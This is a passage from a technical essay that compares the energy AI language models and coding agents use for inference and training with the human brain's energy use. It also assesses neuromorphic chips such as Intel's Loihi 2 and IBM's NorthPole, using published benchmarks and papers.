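The range for 100 requests depends on whether the GPU uses all its memory bandwidth or still only 27%. These estimates are rough because they combine measurements of different models and assume that idle power stays at 210 watts. As a check, *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) gives a figure of 26 picojoules per bit for an H100 that draws its full 700 watts while reading memory at top speed. The estimate for one request works out at 33 picojoules per bit.

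Other studies find that idle power matters a great deal. *FCDC* (2026) measured an older GPU, Nvidia's A40, while it did only the attention part of reading a prompt. The GPU used 20 to 1,800 times the energy predicted from its operations and memory traffic, mostly because the prediction left out baseline power. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) simulated a new memory design and found that memory drew at most a third of the power while the model wrote its output. The design used 13% less energy per token, mainly because the processor finished sooner. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) likewise found that running a chip faster can reduce its total energy use, even though the chip draws more power.

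Splitting a model over several GPUs adds another kind of waiting. When GPUs share the work within each layer, they have to synchronise twice per layer, and those that finish early use power while they wait for the others (*TokenJoule*, 2026).

Batching saves a lot of energy because idle power is so large. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that increasing the batch from one request to 64 on an H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports a reduction by a factor of only three to five, probably because even its smallest batches contained several requests.

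OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives figures for gpt-oss-120b itself, on Nvidia's newer GB200. At the most efficient setting, the system handled 105 times as many tokens per kilowatt as at the setting that gave each user the fastest answers. OpenAI used the chips' rated power, not measured power, and counted both prompt and answer tokens. The company says its new chip, Jalapeño, handles 54 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB200 at the same fast speed. If so, much of the energy a GPU uses to produce fast answers is due to the GPU's design, not the model.

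### What a stand-alone machine can't share

The brain saves energy by keeping its memory where it computes, and a shared system can get much of the same saving by processing requests in batches. Fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM takes 55 picojoules, but when 100 requests use it, each one's share is 0.55 picojoules, less than the 0.8 needed to read it from a small memory on the chip. In gpt-oss-120b, only the weights that every token uses get the full saving. An expert fetched for a batch of 100 tokens is used by only about three of them on average.

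This saving comes with slower answers for users. Under the table's assumptions, a single user would get about 180 tokens per second, while each of 100 users would get between 13 and 48.

A robot waiting for its own next token can't share the weights it fetches with other users. It can still read prompts efficiently, because many tokens in a prompt use the same fetched weights. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Wrong guesses waste energy, and mixture of experts also reduces the benefit, because different tokens can need different experts. In tests with one user, *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) found that checking ten positions instead of two raised the number of different experts used per layer from 12 to 29. One person could also run ten AI agents at once, but with gpt-oss-120b that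 would cut the weights fetched per token only by a factor of about 2.5.

Another option is to keep all the weights in on-chip memory. The chip companies Groq and Cerebras both tried this, but Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew that memory and both companies had to add outside memory. Adiletta and colleagues note that Groq needs hundreds of processors to hold a large model. Reading a weight from on-chip memory also still typically takes several times as much energy as the calculation that uses it, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*.

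Neuromorphic chips, analog in-memory computing and hardwired weights all try to close this gap by putting the weights where the chip uses them. Liu and colleagues, who propose hardwiring, write that fetching weights consumes most of a system's power. By the estimates above, fetching takes only about a tenth of the energy for a single user, so their claim holds in that case only if it includes the power the GPU draws while it waits. To close the gap, a new chip also has to finish much sooner or draw far less power while it runs.

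Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that energy comparisons depend on batch size and text length. A new chip that used 0.1 joules per token to run gpt-oss-120b would be 13 times as efficient as an H100 serving one user, but only about as efficient as an H100 serving 100 at once.

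## How does the energy AI uses today compare with a person's?

On a busy server, a language model writes a token with much less energy than a person's brain uses in the time it takes to say one. Longer jobs are harder to compare because an AI agent may process millions of tokens to finish one. For a task that takes a person four hours, plausible estimates of the AI's energy use range from about a quarter of the brain's to 15 times as much. Training a large model takes thousands of times more energy than a person's brain uses while growing up, but any number of people can use the trained model.

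### Energy per token

In August 2026, OpenAI published results for its Jalapeño chip on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The benchmark measures how many tokens a system handles in total and how quickly each user gets them. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

In OpenAI's best result for gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia's GB200, each answer token took 0.2 joules, including the energy for reading the prompt. OpenAI reports this result as 44,960 "mixed" tokens per second per kilowatt, counting prompt and answer tokens alike. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules per second, and the system processes nine mixed tokens for each answer token, so the energy per answer token is 9,000 joules divided by 44,960.

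The table shows the other results, converted in the same way. DeepSeek R1, with about 670 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, are larger Chinese models. The last column compares the chips at the highest speed Nvidia's system could give one user, which was 535 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b, 169 for DeepSeek R1 and 182 for Kimi K2.5.

| Joules per answer token | Most efficient setting | Nvidia's top speed for one user |
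|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on GB200 | 0.20 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b on Jalapeño | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 on GB300 | 0.76 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 on GB300 | 0.76 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 on Jalapeño | 0.49 | 1.3 |

These figures use rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but sustained no more than 550 in these tests, so its true figures should be at least a fifth lower. OpenAI gives no measured power for Nvidia's chips, so the ratio between the two companies' chips is less certain.

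A person who speaks 150 words a minute says about 3.3 tokens per second. If the brain runs on 20 watts, that comes to 6 joules per token, or 4.5 at the 200 words a minute that Olin-Ammentorp assumes. At the most efficient settings, gpt-oss-120b on the GB200 uses a thirtieth as much energy per token as the 150-word-a-minute speaker, and Kimi K2.5 on the GB300 uses an eighth. At their top speeds, Nvidia's systems use 3.5 to 13 times as much energy per token as that speaker, but they write 50 to 160 times as fast as a person talks.

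Generating tokens at those speeds takes so much energy because few users share each chip. At 535 tokens per second, 21 joules per token is 11 kilowatts for each user, the rated power of nine GB200 chips. In one set-up described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's total output about 30-fold.

Some of this loss comes from the delays in starting a GPU's many small calculations. SemiAnalysis describes a system called TileRT that reduces these delays by combining the calculations into one program that runs continuously. On eight Nvidia B200 chips, it ran the model GLM-5.1 at 340 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 181 for the fastest earlier result. But it can serve only one request at a time, so it doesn't spread the energy over more users.

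### What the comparison with speech leaves out

This comparison leaves out the energy the speaker would use to read the prompt. The benchmark's prompts are about 6,000 words long, which would take a person 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading would use about 29,000 joules, or another 29 joules for each of the 1,000 answer tokens. That brings the person's total to 35 joules per token, more than gpt-oss-120b uses on a GB200 even at its top speed.

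A comparison based on speech also leaves out silent thought. Over the four hours an analyst takes to produce a 1,000-word report, the analyst's brain uses 288,000 joules, or about 216 joules per token. Language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning before answering, which also takes energy. At 0.2 joules per token, a model could write about a thousand tokens for every token in the finished report before it used as much energy as the analyst's brain.

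The person may write a better report than the model. InferenceX measures how efficiently a system produces tokens, not whether they make a good report, and gpt-oss-120b is well behind the best models. A stronger model may need more energy per token, but the companies with the strongest models publish very little about their energy use.

The benchmark figures also cover only the AI chips, leaving out cooling and the data centre's other hardware. Google's measurements, described below, imply that the total is about 1.7 times the energy of the chips alone. For the data centre that trained xAI's model Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes a factor of 2.03 for other hardware and another 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, or about 2.4 altogether. These corrections raise gpt-oss-120b's 0.2 joules to between 0.34 and 0.49, still less than a tenth of the energy a person uses to speak a token.

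### Energy per answer

For ordinary chat, we have a direct measurement of the total energy, so we don't have to multiply joules per token by the number of tokens. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant, including those kept idle in case demand surged, and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

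In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, and idle machines and the building's overhead used about 0.02 each. Elsworth and colleagues got a lower figure, 0.10 watt-hours, when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. They also cite two measurements of the same 70-billion-weight Llama model that differ sixfold because the testers ran it differently and counted different things.

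Google does not say how long the median answer was. If it was 400 tokens, the length Mistral used for a similar estimate of its own assistant, Gemini used about 2.2 joules per token. That is about 11 times the GB200's best result for gpt-oss-120b, but about a third of the figure for speech.

Google arrived at 0.24 watt-hours by calculating the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranking the models by that average, and taking the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. The result is therefore not quite the energy of a typical prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few prompts with very long texts or run on underused machines would raise the average considerably. A median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but comparing all the work AI does with all the energy it uses would require the average.

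The figure is also out of date. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year before the measurement, mostly through better models, and companies have since released models that reason for longer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate of about 0.6 watt-hours for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy for developing the model. That would run a brain for 108 seconds.

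A person could speak about 110 to 270 words in 43 to 108 seconds, so someone who already knows the answer may use about as much energy as the chatbot. The chatbot uses less if the person would have to look something up or write a careful draft. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman argued that the fair way to compare people with trained models is by the energy each uses to answer a question, and that "probably, AI has already caught up" by this measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query predates GPT-5 and its successors. Even so, the chat measurements support Altman's claim for short written answers that the model gets right.

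Questions that need long reasoning take more energy, but people also find them harder. *Where Do the Joules Go?* measured an average of 4,625 joules for problem solving, which is as much energy as a brain uses in almost four minutes. Google's correction for the rest of the data centre raises that to under seven minutes. With that correction, if a model correctly solves a problem that would take a person an hour, it uses about a ninth as much energy as the person's brain.

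### Coding agents

Agents use far more energy than chatbots because they call a model again after every step. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, cites an estimate that electricity use per AI task varies by a factor of more than 100,000. Sorting a short text uses thousandths of a watt-hour, while an agent task that calls a leading model 5 to 50 times uses 50 to 500 watt-hours.

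The number of tokens an AI agent uses is hard to predict, even for a particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that some runs of a coding agent used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. Token use also varied between models. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The agents' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual use.

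Hausfather studied eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps an exact record of tokens. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote only 0.4% of these. Another 96% were earlier parts of the session, which the model reread from its KV cache at each step.

The token counts are exact, but Hausfather had to estimate the energy. He assumed that reading a token from the cache takes 10% as much energy as processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. Prices may not reflect energy closely, so he also tried 1% and 25%. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours over the eight weeks, with a range of 70 to 330. The median session used about ten million tokens and 600 watt-hours, with a plausible range of 250 to 1,200 watt-hours.

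Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made an earlier estimate from a similar record. Couch used the energy of an ordinary chatbot query to work out the energy for each kind of token, then multiplied by the number of each kind in his own sessions. According to The Climate Brink, Couch's median session used 592,000 tokens and 41 watt-hours. Both estimates come to between 0.2 and 0.25 joules per token, counting cached tokens, so Hausfather's sessions used about 15 times as much energy mainly because they used more tokens. Hausfather also ran several agents at once on large data analyses.

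Hunner (2026) reports that Couch's use of Claude Code took about 1,300 watt-hours a day, while Hausfather's averaged 3,000. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day. To match a brain's work per watt-hour, Couch's agents would have to do the daily work of about 8 people, and Hausfather's the work of about 19.

Measurements of the chips alone give a much lower figure. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public code. It counts how many agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed, and measures the chips' power draw. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on its GB300 system, or 16 watts each. The older H200 ran 2,600 per megawatt, or 385 watts each.

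So on the newest hardware in this test, the chips used less power per agent than a brain does. Correcting for other equipment and cooling raises the 16 watts to between 28 and 40, or one to two times a brain's power. These results are for the slowest speed tested, about 20 tokens per second for each agent (one of Nvidia's descriptions gives 30). Nvidia itself also tuned the software for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and expects that others could improve the H200's score.

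Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, may further reduce the energy that fast agents use. In Nvidia's own tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second, it handled up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300. SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed that result.

### A task of several hours

Suppose an agent can complete a programming task in one typical session, and the same task takes a skilled person four hours. The person's brain uses 80 watt-hours in that time. The table compares this with the energy used in Couch's and Hausfather's median sessions, and with an estimate based on the power measurements.

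| | Watt-hours | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Person's brain | 80 | 1 |
| Person's whole body | 400 | 5 times |
| Agent, using AgentPerf power measurements | 21–30 | 0.3–0.4 times |
| Agent, Couch's median session | 41 | half |
| Agent, The Climate Brink's median session | 600 (250–1,200) | 7.5 times (3–15) |

The AgentPerf row is an estimate for a session like Hausfather's running on the GB300. If 0.4% of the session's ten million tokens are new text, the model would write 40,000 tokens. That would take 33 minutes at 20 tokens per second, or perhaps 45 with pauses while the agent's tools run. At 28 to 40 watts, a 45-minute session would use 21 to 30 watt-hours.

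This is probably too low for a session that long. The benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens of input. SemiAnalysis is preparing a test based on real Claude Code and Codex sessions, where the median is 140,000. Each chip can serve fewer agents when inputs are that long. Claude may also need more energy per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Hausfather's much higher figure depends on a value for energy per token that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

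The comparison also depends on how much work a session replaces. A session that uses 600 watt-hours matches the brain only if it does work that would take a person 30 hours, while one that uses 41 watt-hours needs to replace only two hours of work. If half of an agent's attempts fail, each successful session must replace twice as much work to match the brain.

A fuller comparison would include the person's equipment. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts, so four hours of work on it would take 200 watt-hours, more than twice what the brain uses in that time. The whole body and the laptop together use 600 watt-hours, the same as Hausfather's median session. But the agent also needs a person to direct it. Hausfather typed about 20 prompts a day and presumably spent time checking the results.

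These comparisons measure efficiency, not AI's effect on the world's energy use. When a programmer hands a task to an agent, the programmer's brain still draws 20 watts, so the agent's electricity is additional. Even an agent ten times as efficient as a brain would increase total energy use unless its work saved energy elsewhere.

### Training a model and raising a person

At the same summit, Altman said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", because it takes about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

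A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours (million watt-hours). The whole body uses at most about 17.5 megawatt-hours in that time, since an adult's body needs 100 watts and a child's needs less.

Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours (billion watt-hours). It started from 246 million hours on H100 chips, each with a maximum power of 700 watts, then added other hardware and cooling and assumed that the machines drew three quarters of their maximum power on average. *Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, says the training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use 62 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 18,000 brains, or 3,500 whole bodies, use while growing up. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies partly on vague public statements from xAI.

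A run of 10²⁶ operations is a realistic size for a leading model. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less computing than this. Some of them were the most capable models available when they came out. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

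The energy needed for 10²⁶ operations is also falling. Hausfather reports that Nvidia's B300 uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as the H100 when each chip runs at the lowest precision it supports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, not only from more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The energy needed to train a model of a given ability should therefore fall faster than the energy per operation.

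### Does evolution count as training?

Altman also argued that the comparison should include evolution, because each person depends on the roughly 100 billion people who lived before. On this view, training a model corresponds to evolving a brain, and running a model corresponds to using one. The comparison then heavily favours AI. Rough estimates of all the computing done by nervous systems since social insects appeared, about 150 million years ago, start at 10³⁸ operations, a trillion times as many as in a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

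People learn most of what they know during their lifetimes rather than inheriting it. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to set the strengths of hundreds of trillions of synapses. It is more like the program that trains a model than the model's weights, which are closer to what a person learns in a lifetime. If the energy used in human evolution counts toward a person's total, it should count toward AI's too, since evolved people designed the models and wrote the text they learn from.

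The comparison with a single lifetime therefore seems fairer, at least for the abilities of an ordinary competent adult. For rare skills, it favors people too much. For example, thousands of children study the board game Go seriously for each one who becomes a world champion, and each new champion has to learn the game from the beginning.

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does the equivalent of about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. A run of 10²⁶ operations does 160 times as many, and each operation on Grok 4's hardware took about 110 times as much energy as one in the brain. Multiplying these two factors gives the energy ratio of about 18,000. A higher or lower estimate of the brain's operations would raise one factor and lower the other, but the ratio would stay the same because it depends only on energy.

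The comparison could also start with sunlight. Crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while good solar panels turn over 20% into electricity, so a field of panels could supply a computer with at least 20 times as much energy as the same field of crops could supply to people. This affects how much land each would need, but it doesn't show how efficiently brains and chips use the energy they receive. xAI also trained Grok 4 in a data centre that ran mainly on natural gas rather than solar power.

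### Sharing the energy for training

A company needs to train each model only once, however much energy that takes, while every person has to grow up separately. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. 62 gigawatt-hours divided among a billion people is 62 watt-hours each, about as much as a brain uses in three hours.

The final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model, because companies also run experiments and train models that they never release. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Including the other computing would raise the energy at least fourfold, to about 250 gigawatt-hours. Divided among a billion users, this is still only as much energy as each person's brain uses in about 12 hours,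 although a company may replace the model within a year.

The energy a person's brain uses while growing up, about 3.5 megawatt-hours, has to be spread over one career. If someone works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, it adds 44 watt-hours to each hour of work, more than twice the 20 watt-hours the brain uses during the hour itself. With upbringing included, the four-hour programming task takes the person's brain about 255 watt-hours instead of 80.

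When a model is widely used, training therefore adds a smaller percentage to the energy of each task than growing up does for a person. The 0.6 watt-hours that Ostrovsky gives for a chatbot message, which includes a share of development, would run a brain for less than two minutes. But if only 1,000 people ever used a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, each person's share of the training energy would be 62 megawatt-hours, as much as nearly 18 brains use while growing up.

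## How much energy do neuromorphic chips save?

Neuromorphic chips copy features of nervous systems, mainly by keeping memory next to computation and working only when a signal arrives. On small sensing tasks, they reportedly use 25 to 100 times less energy than conventional chips. The savings on language models are much smaller so far. In the most direct test, a neuromorphic system running a very small model used about half as much energy per token as a small GPU running similar models.

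### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron passes on a number, and the chip multiplies it by the weight of every connection, even if the number is close to zero. A spiking neuron imitates a nerve cell by sending either a spike or nothing. It adds up its inputs over time, sends a spike when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. Part of the total leaks away at every step, so old inputs count for less than recent ones.

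Engineers call this the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give an equation for it, which in its simplest form is:

**v(t + 1) = λ × v(t) × (1 − s(t)) + x(t + 1)**

Here *v* is the neuron's running total, *x* is the new input, and λ is the share of the total that is kept at each step. The value of *s* is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, so firing clears the total before the next input arrives.

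Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives an input of 0.5 at every step. Its total goes from 0.5 to 0.9 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5) and then to 1.22, so it fires every third step. If the input is only 0.15 per step, the total levels off at 0.75 and the neuron never fires.

A neuromorphic chip does almost no work for a neuron that isn't firing. If a neuron has 1,000 connections and fires on 2 steps out of 100, the chip looks up and adds 2,000 weights instead of 100,000. It doesn't multiply either, because every spike is the same size. The chip still uses some energy to update each neuron's total and to keep its circuits on.

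### Why frequent firing removes the saving

A spike carries much less information than an 8-bit number, so a spiking neuron may need several time steps to express the same value. Pan and colleagues cite figures for an older manufacturing process, in which multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers takes 0.23 picojoules and adding alone takes 0.03. If only arithmetic used energy, a neuron could send seven spikes for each value and still save energy.

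But the chip also has to carry each spike to its destinations and look up the weights there. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) includes this energy and compares spiking networks with quantised ordinary networks that carry the same information. For typical neuromorphic hardware, it recommends spiking networks only if they need at most five time steps and their neurons fire in less than about 5.7% of those steps, which is under 0.3 spikes per neuron for each input. Above those limits, the quantised network often uses less energy.

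The brain is well within this range. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, a neuron in the cortex would fire on only 0.16% of steps lasting a hundredth of a second each.

The reported energy saving depends as much on which network is used for comparison as on the firing rate. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) calculates that time steps in a spiking network are comparable to bits in an ordinary one, so a four-step spiking network should be compared with a 4-bit ordinary network. If researchers compare it with a 16-bit network, much of the saving they find may come from lower precision, which a conventional chip can use too.

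### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip with about 120 small cores, each of which can simulate up to 8,192 neurons and has its own memory. The neurons can send numbers of up to 32 bits instead of plain spikes. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It is the size of a microwave oven, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

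Intel reports that its Hala Point system can perform more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, 15 times the figure used earlier for a current AI chip. In the test, Intel removed nine out of ten connections from a neural network and kept only 10% of its neurons active. The system then had to perform only about 1% of the full network's operations, but Intel's figure appears to include the ones it skipped. Without them, the figure would be about 0.15 trillion per joule. Dividing the system's reported maximum speed, 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, by its maximum power gives a similar result.

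Skipping operations is a real saving if the thinned-out network is still accurate enough for its task. Intel fed the network random noise, so we can't tell from this test whether it is.

The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”* scales Hala Point up to 100 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. The larger system would draw 226 kilowatts, about 11,310 times as much as the brain. However, matching the number of neurons leaves out most of what determines how much computing a brain does. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, while Lennie's figure for the cortex is 17,500. On the other hand, Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does.

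The table shows how much the answer changes if the machine has to match something else. It uses the synapse and signal counts given earlier and assumes that power rises in proportion to system size.

| What the Loihi 2 system has to match | Power | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion neurons | 226 kW | 11,310 times |
| 10¹⁵ synapses (Meier) | 20 MW | 1 million times |
| 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second (Meier) | 6.8 kW | 340 times |
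| 5 × 10¹³ synaptic signals per second (Lennie, cortex only) | 340 W | 17 times |

These machines might not be able to do a person's work, because nobody knows how to connect 100 billion artificial neurons so that they think like a brain. Language models already do some of that work without spiking neurons.

### Sensing and control

Neuromorphic chips save the most energy when their input changes little. Riaz describes event cameras, whose pixels send a signal only when they detect a change. An ordinary camera with a million pixels sends 30 million values per second at 30 frames a second. If only 1% of the pixels change between frames, an event camera sends about 300,000 signals per second, and a spiking chip doesn't have to process the rest of the scene. The Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power cameras and sensors.

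Intel says systems based on its Loihi chips can use a hundredth of the energy of conventional processors, at up to 50 times the speed. It bases this on published tests that include small video and audio tasks. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that identifies emotions from electrical brain signals in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks.

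IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory beside computation but doesn't use spikes. According to The Next Platform, it processes 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a GPU of similar size made with similar technology.

The largest ratio is for controlling movement. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that a chip solved problems with 10,000 times fewer calculations. The chip's energy saving could be far smaller, because chips also use energy when moving data and when idle.

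These jobs are also tiny compared with running a large language model. If a sensor's processor draws one watt, even a 100-fold reduction saves less than one watt. That would be useful in a robot with a 20-watt power budget, but it wouldn't reduce the energy the robot needs for reasoning and language.

### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. The model's design avoids matrix multiplication, in which an ordinary model multiplies a long list of numbers by a large table of weights.

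In most of this model, each weight is negative, zero or positive, and the nonzero weights all share one size. The chip therefore subtracts, skips or adds each incoming number, then rescales the total. About 35% of the weights are zero, so the chip can skip that share of the additions.

Each layer of the model also keeps a fixed-length list of 1,024 numbers as its memory of the text, instead of using attention and a KV cache. For each new token, the layer calculates how much of each old number to keep and how much of a new one to mix in. If the old number is 2, the new one is 5 and the share to keep is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The chip still multiplies here, but only number by number, which takes far fewer operations than multiplying by a whole table.

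This memory never grows, so the model uses as much energy for the 16,000th token as for the 500th. But a fixed memory can lose details of a long text. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the related method that the SpikingBrain models use.

Abreu and colleagues put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip and compared the system with two ordinary language models running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. Each system handled one request at a time.

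| While writing | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| 400-million-weight model on Jetson | 13–15 | 0.72–1.2 |
| 500-million-weight model on Jetson | 13–15 | 0.79–1.2 |

Loihi 2 was about three times as fast and used roughly half as much energy, or a third as much with the longest texts. It had a smaller advantage when reading prompts. At 8,000 tokens, the larger Jetson model used only about a fifth more energy per token than Loihi 2.

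The factor of two doesn't measure what the neuromorphic chip itself saves, because the comparison also changes the model and the precision. The Jetson ran its models with 16-bit weights, although 4-bit weights would have cut the data it had to fetch by a factor of four. It couldn't run the model designed for Loihi 2 because it didn't support the necessary software. The comparison with an H100, which used about 10 joules per token for the same model, doesn't measure the neuromorphic chip's savings either, because an H100 is far too large for a single user of such a small model.

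Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They measured energy use on working chips but left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would take about seven more chips. Their earlier estimate, based on a test of one chip, was 0.059 joules per token. The 24-chip system used seven times as much, partly because its chips have to communicate with each other. The researchers expect better software to bring the system's energy use closer to the original estimate.

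The model is also weak. On six multiple-choice tests it averaged about 40%, where guessing would give about 33%. The 500-million-weight model scored 51%.

At 41.5 tokens per second, the Loihi 2 system draws about 17 watts, nearly as much as a human brain. It uses twice as much energy per token as gpt-oss-120b does on a busy GB200, even though gpt-oss-120b uses 14 times as many weights per token. Loihi 2 doesn't need many users to run efficiently, as the GB200 does, but a stand-alone machine with human-level AI would need a far better model than this one.

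### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of on-chip memory. It runs ordinary, quantised neural networks, so it can be used to test whether keeping memory beside computation saves energy even without spikes.

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Together, the cards generated 28,356 tokens per second at 672 watts. The paper's headline claim is that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100. The table shows how much that ratio depends on the number of users.

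| | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token for each user | Joules per token | Compared with NorthPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 | 0.024 | 1 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 9 times |
| L4 | 1 | 9.3 | 0.67 | 28 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46 | 0.052 | 2.2 times |

The ratio of 72.7 compares NorthPole serving 28 requests with an H100 serving one. NorthPole's advantage is only 2.2 times against the smaller L4 with 64 requests. Appuswamy and colleagues measured NorthPole's power but assumed a fixed power for each GPU, 700 watts for the H100. If the H100 drew only 34% of that, the share Adiletta and colleagues measured during writing, the ratio of 72.7 would fall to about 25. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit numbers for the rest of the calculation.

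But NorthPole achieved this with a much older manufacturing process than the L4's, and each user got tokens 47 times as fast. NorthPole therefore largely avoids the GPUs' trade-off between speed and efficiency. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute this mainly to its fast on-chip memory and secondarily to its lower precision.

A larger model needs many more cards because each card holds so little. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. It wrote 10,341 tokens per second and drew 10 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token, which is 40 times as much as the smaller model used. The system had five times as many cards and wrote about a third as many tokens per second. Its power measurement also included the servers and their fans, while the smaller model's covered only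 the cards.

With a similar correction for other equipment, gpt-oss-120b on a GB200 uses 0.34 to 0.49 joules per token at its most efficient setting. NorthPole compares much better when users want fast answers. It gave each of its 28 users about 360 tokens per second. The GB200's chips alone used 21 joules per token at 535 tokens per second.

DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers, although it fits on a single H100. If each server drew as much power as in their test, the system would take about 47 kilowatts. That might be efficient with enough users, but running it for one person would take as much power as more than 2,300 brains.

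### Spiking language models

Pan and colleagues converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, into two spiking models called SpikingBrain, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They report that spikes cut the energy for arithmetic by 97.7%, or a factor of 43, while the models' average test scores fell by about 2%.

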